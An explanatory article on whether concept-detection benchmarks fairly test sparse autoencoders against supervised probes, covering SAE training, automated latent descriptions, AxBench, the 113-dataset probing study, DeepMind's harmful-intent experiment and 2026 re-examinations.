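# Are tasks with pre-labelled concepts a fair test of interpretability methods meant for discovery?

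## Sparse autoencoders, probes and the tasks in dispute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into many thousands of components. They hope each component will match one thing a person can name, such as a mention of a protest or a line of Python code. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do from the computations inside them. Researchers don't specify the components in advance, so advocates see SAEs as a tool for discovery.

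In 2025 several groups tested SAEs on detecting concepts that the researchers had already named, using examples they had labelled. Simple classifiers trained on the labels did better. Critics replied that this was an unfair test of a method meant for discovery, because the concepts were already known and the classifiers had labels that nobody would have when examining a model for a problem no one anticipated.

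*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can break a network into components and then ask what each one does, or they can propose a concept and then look for the component that corresponds to it. SAEs come from the first approach, and probes, the classifiers that beat them, come from the second.

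### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small models, and in one of them, Pythia-70M, the list has 512 entries.

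Most entries are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so inspecting entries one by one is not enough to read a model. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found that the entry that best tracked apostrophes carried different information at different strengths of activation. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more concepts than it has entries by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations, that is, a particular mixture of many entries.

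A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so any further directions must overlap with these. For example, three concepts in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along each of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. If two are present at strength 1, each reads only 0.5, and if all three are, they cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once, a condition that SAEs exploit.

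### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. An encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, write the standard version as follows, for an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and an SAE with $n$ units:

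$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each unit is called a latent. Many papers call it a "feature", but that word also has other meanings in the field. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and the latent's value grows with the match between that row and the activation. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent, which is that latent's direction. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its latent's value, plus $b_{\text{pre}}$. The latents and their directions together are called the dictionary.

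Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of all latent values, so the SAE pays for each latent it uses; the constant $\lambda$ sets the price. The penalty has a side effect, which is that it pushes every active value towards zero, including those that ought to be large. The alternative that Gao and colleagues recommend drops the penalty and imposes sparsity directly, by keeping the $k$ largest values and setting the rest to zero:

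$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

With this design they trained an SAE of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

Neither loss uses labels, because the activations are both the input and the target. People still influence the result, above all by choosing the training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had one.

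A low loss also does not guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, which would explain nothing. Actual SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

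### How a latent gets its description

Training a sparse autoencoder produces numbered latents without names. There are too many for people to read one by one, so researchers have a language model write a short description of each. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) sets out a three-step procedure for this.

1. They run the SAE over 10 million tokens of varied text and record where each latent is active.
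2. They show a language model 40 short passages that activate a given latent, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask what the passages have in common.
3. They give the resulting description to a language model that has not seen those passages, and ask it to tell fresh passages that activate the latent from passages that do not. Its accuracy is the description's score.

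In their example, the passages include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the description refers to words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. They estimate that writing descriptions for a million latents would cost about $200.

The choice of passages matters a good deal. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations come out precise but miss the latent's weaker uses, while a sample spread evenly over all strengths can give something too vague to be of use. Rare latents are a further problem: in one SAE with 131,000 latents, about 15% never became active anywhere in the 10 million tokens, so there was nothing to show the language model. (With text closer to what the SAE had trained on, that share fell to 1%.)

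Descriptions can also be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, yet its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The problem persists in later work. *SAEExplainer* (2026) still lists prompting a language model with strongly activating texts among the main approaches, and says that existing methods rarely learn from descriptions that sound plausible but fail to trigger the latent. Wrong descriptions matter for discovery because an investigator without labels finds a latent mostly by reading its description.

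### Dense probes and SAE probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether some concept is present in the input. It needs labelled examples: inputs marked $y = 1$ if they have the concept and $y = 0$ if they lack it. The dense probe reads the whole activation, and its usual form is logistic regression:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

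The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training picks the weights that make the labels of the $n$ training examples most probable, which means minimising the cross-entropy

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\,y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\,\big]$$

together with a penalty on large weights that discourages the probe from memorising its examples. The weights $w$ form a direction in activation space, just as an SAE latent has a direction. The probe's direction comes from the labels, and the latent's comes from the effort to rebuild activations.

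An SAE probe uses the same logistic regression on a different input. Kantamneni and colleagues pass every training example through the SAE's encoder, and for each latent $i$ they work out two averages: $m_i^{+}$, its mean value over the examples with the concept, and $m_i^{-}$, its mean value over those without. The size of the gap between them is the latent's score:

$$\Delta_i = \lvert m_i^{+} - m_i^{-} \rvert$$

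They keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences and fit the regression on those alone. They use $k = 16$ for a probe that a person could inspect and $k = 128$ for better performance. The SAE is trained without labels, but the SAE probe uses labels both to choose its latents and to weight them.

SAEs can also be tested on such tasks with less help from the labels. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, tests SAEs by scoring each text with the value of a single latent. One version uses the latent whose existing description supplied the concept, and the other uses the labelled examples to pick the latent that best separates the classes.

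### What a known-concept detection task is

In a known-concept detection task, investigators state a concept in ordinary language, label examples as having or lacking it, and compare how well different methods predict the labels of held-out examples. One of the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled is to predict whether a name belongs to a basketball player. "Jimmy Butler" has the label 1 and "Steve Balboni", a baseball player, has the label 0. The researchers feed each name to Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and save the activation at the name's last token. They train a dense probe and an SAE probe on up to 1,024 labelled names and compare them on names not used in training.

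The measure of success is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores two basketball players at 0.9 and 0.4 and two other athletes at 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a player and a non-player, three are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it needs no threshold for what counts as a detection, but it also doesn't show how many false alarms a probe would raise where the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested their methods on a set in which only about 1% of the texts had the concept, using a measure that penalises false alarms.

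Other tasks in the collection of 113 involve judging whether a tweet is happy, a headline made the front page, or a sentence is grammatical. Wu and colleagues built more uniform tasks by drawing 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents and having a language model write texts that express each one. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. The held-out texts included hard negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

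In the basketball task, the negative examples are other athletes, so the labels specify the relevant contrast as well as the concept. The contrast is between basketball and other sports, not between athletes and everyone else. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) say more generally that concepts are inputs in such tasks and outputs in discovery.

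SAE researchers were using labelled tasks before the dispute began. In 2024 Gao and colleagues collected 61 labelled datasets, on subjects such as sentiment and the language of a text, and checked how well the best single latent predicted each label. They treated the result as one sign of a good SAE, reasoning that a good SAE should contain the concepts a model is expected to have. They acknowledged the drawback that the measure relies on "strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural".

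### The course of the dispute

*AxBench*, from a group based mostly at Stanford, appeared in January 2025. It tested both detection and steering, in which researchers add a concept's direction to the activations while the model writes, to make the concept appear in the output. SAEs did worse than simple baselines at both tasks. Wu and colleagues noted in the paper that their supervised methods, unlike SAEs, require concepts to be known beforehand, which later became an objection to the benchmark. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for SAE probes, even where data were scarce or labels noisy, but said they could not rule out that SAEs were useful for other tasks.

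In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had released the SAEs for Google's Gemma models that both studies used, announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a post that also reported their own test, in which SAE probes again did worse than dense probes, this time at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious ends, they should already make something new possible. They called their own result "disheartening" but said it would not have changed their priorities by itself. They were persuaded by the accumulation of negative results, with few clear successes to set against them. This evidence was not wholly independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the February study and the DeepMind post.

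The team still expected SAEs to help with exploratory debugging of puzzling model behaviour, and it counted auditing models and generating hypotheses about labelled text among the "signs of life". Defenders of SAEs came to base their case on similar uses.

That defence came in June 2025, when Peng and colleagues, at Cornell and Berkeley, released the first version of their paper. They accept the negative results but argue that these concern only known concepts. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. It reports no new experiments and bases its argument on sorting published results by whether the concept was given in advance or had to be found. Others contested the results themselves. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) reported that SAEs came close to a fine-tuning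 method on the steering half of *AxBench* once a supervised procedure had selected and labelled the latents.

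## What the experiments with labelled concepts found

Kantamneni and colleagues had some reason to expect SAE probes to outperform ordinary ones. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit chance patterns in the data when examples are few or their labels unreliable. A probe that uses only a few latents is less likely to do that, and if each latent matches a meaningful concept, its inputs are also more useful. They therefore tested SAE probes in several conditions where ordinary probes tend to perform poorly.

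### Detecting 113 named concepts

They wanted to know whether someone who already has good classifiers gains anything by adding SAE probes. The existing toolkit held five methods, all of which read the whole activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour method, an ensemble of decision trees, and a small neural network. For each task they tuned all five, picked the one with the highest AUC on validation examples, and measured its AUC on separate test examples. Then they did the same with SAE probes in the toolkit. If $P$ is the set of ordinary methods and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the gain is

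$$G = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } P \cup S\big) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } P\big)$$

where "best" means best on the validation examples. $G$ can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test examples, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation but 0.88 on test. The SAE probe gets picked, and the toolkit is worse for having it.

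The SAE probes used dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. Choosing latents by $\Delta_i$, the gap between the class means, is crude because the gap is in raw activation units, so a latent with large activations can outrank one with smaller activations that separates the classes more cleanly. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, the top eight latents included one described as mentions of living rooms and parlours, but also one for numbers and dates and another for computer systems and engineering.

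With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues did not find this surprising, because dense probes already work well with plenty of good data. They had hoped SAE probes would help in four harder conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | What they compared |
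|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | Positives from 5% to 95% of examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes |
| Noisy labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| Shifted data | Test examples altered in 8 datasets | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

The researchers compared the methods directly in the last two conditions because the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples and so could not be used to choose a method. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise, and on shifted data they often did worse than logistic regression. Validation scores favoured SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets in some settings, but this overstates their advantage, because with very few examples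 most methods had a perfect validation score and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

The living-room task shows one way an SAE probe fails on shifted data. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was much more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and not active at all on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", did not indicate this. They had first suspected that the probes were relying on irrelevant latents, and tried discarding those whose descriptions seemed unrelated to the task. This raised AUC on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift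 had lowered it.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain a contrary result from 2024, when researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting text related to biological weapons. The Anthropic researchers had used each latent's largest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. Switching to the Anthropic approach raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baseline from 2.2% to 19.6%. The baseline still used only the last token, so they replaced it with a probe that learns how to score each token and how much weight to give it. The SAE share then fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a method that used the whole text with one that didn't.

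Repeating the main experiments on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, also gave no average gain. Across eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better on the tasks, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues published the study at ICML in July 2025 with the same conclusions in the abstract.

### Harmful intent on unfamiliar requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detectors for one concept, whether a user is asking for something harmful, and focused mostly on how well the detectors worked on unfamiliar data. They reasoned, much as in the 113-task study, that a probe on a few latents should pick up the essential parts of harmful intent, while a dense probe might also pick up incidental features of the training data and fail when those changed.

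The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a collection for testing whether models refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added text that people use to get round a model's refusals to some harmful requests. They also placed some alarming requests inside a harmless task about the text itself, so that the words looked dangerous but nobody was asking for harm. The 3,850 unfamiliar test examples came from different datasets than the 4,046 training examples and disguised the requests differently.

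The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same type, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The SAEs may have done worse than the dense probe because they had not been trained on real conversations. DeepMind had trained the SAEs it released for the chat version of Gemma on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. The team therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant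 difference.

They also checked whether the SAE preserved the signal by training a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. On familiar test data, the score fell by only about 0.002. On unfamiliar data, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with SAEs fine-tuned on chat. So the reconstruction had already lost part of what made the dense probe robust before anyone selected latents.

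Smith and colleagues offered several explanations and did not claim to know which was right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the dictionary may lack directions that matter, or it may represent misleading cues just as well as the real ones. Researchers disagree about whether a missing concept shows that a dictionary is poor. Because the dense probe scored 0.999, an SAE probe could at best match it, so the experiment could reveal a weakness in SAEs but hardly any strength. It was still a fair test of the team's prediction, since they had expected dense probes to do poorly on unfamiliar requests.

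### Concepts drawn from the SAEs' own descriptions

Wu and colleagues drew their concepts from descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept in *AxBench* had at least one latent that supposedly stood for it. They compared SAEs with a range of supervised methods at four sites, two layers in each of two Gemma models. The simplest of these methods, the difference of means, takes the average activation $h$ over positive examples minus the average over negative ones:

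$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = h \cdot w$$

The method requires no training beyond taking two averages. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of $w$ to its activations. A language model then rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0.

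| Method | Detection (mean AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking or instructing a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, latent picked with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
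| SAE, latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

SAEs averaged 0.695 in detection when latents were chosen by their descriptions and 0.917 when they were chosen using the labels. The second score was within 0.025 of the best method's. Most of the shortfall in detection therefore came from mismatches between what the descriptions say and when their latents are active. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the descriptions lean towards individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this at least partly explains the poor SAE results.

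So the origin of the list both helps and hurts SAEs. Someone had already matched each concept to a latent, so a poor result can't be excused by saying the dictionary had nothing for the concept. But an error in the matching counts against the SAE, even if the latent responds consistently to something else. This penalty is realistic for an investigator without labels, but it applies to the SAE and its descriptions together, and better descriptions could reduce it without any change to the SAE.

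SAEs and their descriptions had proposed every concept that the supervised methods learned to detect. The benchmark measures how well each method detects a concept that has already been proposed, so its scores don't reflect the SAEs' role in proposing the concepts.

The detection scores as a whole call for some caution, because a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914, about as good as the best SAE version. Wu and colleagues included it to exploit statistical quirks of machine-written text, and its success suggests that much of the task can be done from vocabulary alone. On their set of texts in which the concept was rare, the order of the methods hardly changed and SAEs still did poorly.

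The methods ranked differently at steering than at detection. Prompting was best by a wide margin, and the SAE scored well below the difference of means. But the SAE scored higher than the linear probe, which had easily beaten it at detection. Using labels to pick the SAE latent, which had greatly improved detection, made steering slightly worse. A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily produce it, so a method's detection scores are a poor guide to how well it will steer.

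### Finding faults that nobody had labelled

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by arguing that the negative results concern known concepts. That is true of the main results, but two of these teams also used their SAEs to find things they had not been looking for, and again asked whether a simpler method would have done as well.

Kantamneni and colleagues examined the best single latent for each of their datasets. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, one latent told the two apart with an AUC of 0.82, yet it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe reading the last token could do well without learning anything about style. Other latents revealed similar shortcuts. The best single predictor of whether a headline dated from the Obama presidency was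 a latent that responded to strings of numbers, and on three news datasets the researchers concluded that the best latent was separating texts by length.

In a second case, some of the labels were wrong. CoLA is an established dataset of English sentences marked as grammatical or not. One latent in the largest SAE was active on ungrammatical text. The researchers read the sentences where it was active but the label was "grammatical", and found that many were ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco". They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority view as the corrected label. By that standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. The dataset's creators had found 13% disagreement when they checked the labels against native speakers' judgements, so some of the 25% may be errors by the language models.

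In both cases Kantamneni and colleagues then went back to logistic regression. They ran the classifier that separates human from machine text over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which gives the same clue. They also listed the CoLA sentences that were labelled grammatical but that a logistic regression probe scored as ungrammatical, and most of those were mislabelled as well. They concluded that simple methods could find the same faults.

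Smith and colleagues report a similar case. One of their best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that every harmful example was an instruction, while the harmless set included questions. They also found formatting cues, such as closing brackets, and removed all of these cues before training the probes in their main experiment. This makes their comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the dense probe trained on data that SAEs had helped to clean. They doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand, but thought the other study's method would probably have worked.

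This is evidence about a kind of discovery. Nobody had named "ends in a full stop" or "contains a question" as a concept, or labelled examples of either. The researchers had labels for something else, which they used to decide which latents to read. An investigator with two groups of texts and no idea how they differ is in much the same position. So it is too strong to say that the unfavourable comparisons all concern concepts specified beforehand.

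These comparisons are weak, however. In every case, the researchers used the SAE first. They already knew about the full stops when they ran logistic regression over general text, so they knew what to look for in its output. The information was there, but we don't know whether anyone would have found it without the SAE. Neither team gave two groups of people the same faulty datasets and different tools, or recorded how long each approach took. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged two advantages of SAEs. The tools for browsing latents and their descriptions already exist, and an SAE can separate several cues of differing importance, while a single classifier blends everything that separates two classes into one direction. If punctuation had been only the third most useful cue, it might not have shown up in the classifier's strongest responses.

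The SAE did outperform logistic regression in one comparison on CoLA. The researchers trained logistic regression and an SAE probe with 128 latents on the original, faulty labels, then tested both, along with the single latent, against the corrected labels. Overall, the three had about the same accuracy. On the sentences that CoLA had mislabelled, the single latent did better than the SAE probe, which did considerably better than logistic regression.

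This test favours the latent, though, because it uses only sentences whose original and corrected labels disagree. A classifier that had learned the original labels perfectly would get all of them wrong, so the less a method learns from those labels, the better it does on this test. Because overall accuracy was about equal, the latent must have done worse on the remaining sentences. But its direction came from reconstructing activations, so it could not have copied the annotators' mistakes, which makes it useful for auditing a dataset even if it is a mediocre classifier.

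### Re-examinations in 2026

Two papers from May 2026 revisit this evidence. Jørgensen and Hansen contest the steering half of *AxBench*, arguing that Wu and colleagues used latents with poor names. They replaced the automated descriptions with tags that users of the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites had attached to their own posts, such as "baseball". For each latent and each tag they asked how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They counted a latent as predicting it when the latent was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, and scored the match with a version of the F1 measure:

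$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The factor $c$ makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, so for a tag on 1% of posts each false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They dropped tags that had fewer than 50 posts and latents that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

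On Gemma-2-9B, their steering scores came close to LoRA's for several of the 11 Stack Exchange sites they used, but prompting scored higher. So the title's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is true only of some baselines. On this model, Wu and colleagues' scores were around 0.6 for LoRA, at most 0.32 for the difference of means, and about 1.07 for prompting.

Even the comparison with LoRA is loose. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA figures from the original benchmark, which used different concepts, and did not rerun LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the old descriptions, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts for any method. Their procedure also keeps only concepts that some latent already matches well. The ratings for expressing the concept are better evidence for their main point, since SAE steering scored close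 to prompting under the new names but well below it under the old ones. It seems that many latents control the output as a good name would predict, and that the names in *AxBench* were often bad. But the good names came from labelled data, so the paper improves the SAEs' results on known concepts by adding more supervision, and doesn't show what someone without labels could have found.

In the other paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the reliability of SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs. One test, which uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, was the most reliable of those he examined. Its score with five latents had a standard deviation of only 0.002 over five runs on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two other tests, which delete latents and measure how this affects trained probes, failed basic checks.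 With some settings, their scores went down as an SAE trained for longer, and one of them ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

Chanin knew which dictionary was perfect because he built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. He also ran an artificial version of labelled-concept detection on these activations, and SAEs that recovered the true directions better generally scored higher. But with 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single concepts with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the matching true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A dictionary could therefore pass the detection test almost perfectly while matching the true directions only roughly.

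The test based on the 113 datasets also has trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each with different seeds. With one or five latents, the test detected a small real difference between the variants, but with 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds. This matters for the earlier finding that eight generations of SAE design had brought no significant progress, because noise could have hidden small improvements. It matters much less for the comparison with dense probes, which Chanin did not repeat.

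He does cite a more awkward result from the same year. Korznikov and colleagues reported that baselines built from random features matched trained SAEs in detecting labelled concepts, in the quality of automated descriptions and in editing a model's behaviour. If that result holds up, a good score on any of these tests is weak evidence that training an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

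## The argument that supplied labels make the test unfair

The critics' argument has five steps:

1. A known-concept detection task supplies examples labelled for the target concept.
2. Researchers build supervised probes from exactly such labels.
3. Someone searching for a concept that nobody anticipated has no labels for it.
4. A comparison is fair only if each method gets what it would have in use.
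5. So an SAE that loses to a supervised probe on such a task has not failed as a tool for discovery.

The first two steps of the argument only describe the tasks, and the third depends on how auditors work, which is a separate question. Most of the problems come from the phrases "supervised probes", which includes the SAE probes that lost, and "in use", which has no fixed meaning for a method with several intended uses.

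### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues make a version of the argument without mentioning fairness. It rests on their distinction between concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs, which divides the published results as follows.

| Task | The investigator supplies | The method returns | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A concept | Which texts have it | Worse than baselines |
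| Steering | A concept | Text that expresses it | Worse than baselines |
| Unlearning | A subject to forget | A model that has forgotten it | Negative |
| Generating hypotheses | Texts marked with an outcome, such as clicks | Concepts that predict the outcome | Better than baselines |
| Explaining a model's output | A prompt and the model's answer | Concepts active along the way | Positive, with no baseline mentioned |

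They also explain why the results should divide this way. Many methods can act on a concept once somebody has named it, and some have a built-in advantage. Prompting steers well, for example, because developers train language models to follow instructions. But an SAE provides a list of candidate concepts, which a supervised classifier does not, and the list is short enough to search and varied enough to be worth searching.

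Their best argument is that a test of detection penalises SAEs for errors that matter much less in discovery. Suppose a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks. The investigator can then have every headline annotated for protests and test the hypothesis on the annotations, without using the latent again. So a latent that misses half the protest headlines can still suggest the right hypothesis, even though it would be a poor detector. This argument is stronger than the one about fairness because it holds regardless of who had the labels. The argument is limited, though, because annotation can expose a wrong suggestion but can't supply one that the dictionary never made.

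The sorting is weaker evidence. The case rests mainly on two large negative studies and two positive ones, and they differ in more than whether the concept was supplied. The negative studies were designed to compare SAEs with strong baselines. One of the positive studies introduced a new method, and its first author, Rajiv Movva, is also a lead author of the position paper. The other positive study is on explaining model outputs, and Peng and colleagues report follow-up experiments for it but no competing method. SAEs may look better at discovery partly because fewer people have tried to beat them at it.

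Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they point to newer favourable results, especially on cost. They also concede that someone could accept their division and still think the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts. The negative results would still be the ones that matter to that person.

An unnamed commenter on the DeepMind team's post made the unfairness complaint more directly. The commenter wrote that SAEs are attractive because they are unsupervised and might therefore find the concepts a model actually uses, but the experiment started with a well-defined human concept and looked for it inside the model. A linear probe is close to the optimal tool when it is given clean labelled examples of that concept, so its better performance is unsurprising.

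The commenter also suggested that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which agrees with the benchmark's idea of harmful intent 98% of the time. An SAE that found this concept would have described the model correctly but scored lower on the benchmark. The commenter compared this to a general commanding foreign troops whose idea of honour differs slightly from his. He needs to understand their idea to predict what they will do. The commenter therefore proposed using SAEs to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

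Labels based on the model's own behaviour, such as which requests it refuses, would better test whether latents match the model's own concepts. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind instead counted a request as harmful even when a jailbreak succeeded and the model complied. But this alternative test would still supply labels, and researchers could train a dense probe on those too.

### The SAE probes had the labels too

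In both the 113-task study and the DeepMind experiment, the SAE probes trained on the same labelled examples as the dense probes.

| Method | Who names the concept | What labels for the concept do before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | The investigator, beforehand | Set a weight for every entry of the activation |
| SAE probe | The investigator, beforehand | Choose a few latents and set their weights |
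| Latent picked by its description | The investigator, beforehand | Nothing |
| Open-ended search | Nobody, until the search suggests it | Nothing, though the texts may carry labels for an outcome |

The two kinds of probe had equal supervision, so the experiments compared their inputs, which were the activation's own entries for one and latents for the other. The baseline's access to labels therefore can't explain why one probe beat the other.

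The complaint fits one comparison in *AxBench*, where the supervised methods used labels but the latent was chosen only by its description. Choosing the latent with labels closed most of its gap in detection, so a test that gives labels to only one side is a poor way to compare directions. Even in that comparison, the investigator had already named the concept, whereas in an open-ended search the concept may not be known in advance.

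A critic could reply that the same labels help a dense probe more than an SAE probe, because a dense probe can point in any direction the labels favour, while an SAE probe is limited to directions that training fixed before anyone thought of the concept. That is true, and Smith and colleagues expected it. They said it would be unsurprising for a supervised probe to win on familiar data, and they focused on unfamiliar requests because they wanted a labelled task that suited SAEs.

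Whether the comparison meets the fairness condition therefore depends on the use. A company that wants to catch harmful requests can collect examples of them, so it would use a dense probe trained on labels. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued that if practical usefulness is the justification for SAEs, they should be useful for tasks people care about, and detecting harmful intent is one. The experiment was a fair test of SAEs for that task, but it did not test whether they help someone audit a model for unanticipated problems.

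### What latents can add when labels exist

The commenter and Peng and colleagues both explain the negative results by information. An SAE's encoder computes the latents from the activation and nothing else, so the latents can't hold information about a concept that the activation lacks. If $X$ is the activation, $Z = f(X)$ the latents and $Y$ the label, then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. To see why, take any rule $g$ that predicts the label from the latents. The rule $g(f(X))$ makes the same predictions from the activation. The best possible classifier on the activation is therefore at least as good as the best possible classifier on the latents.

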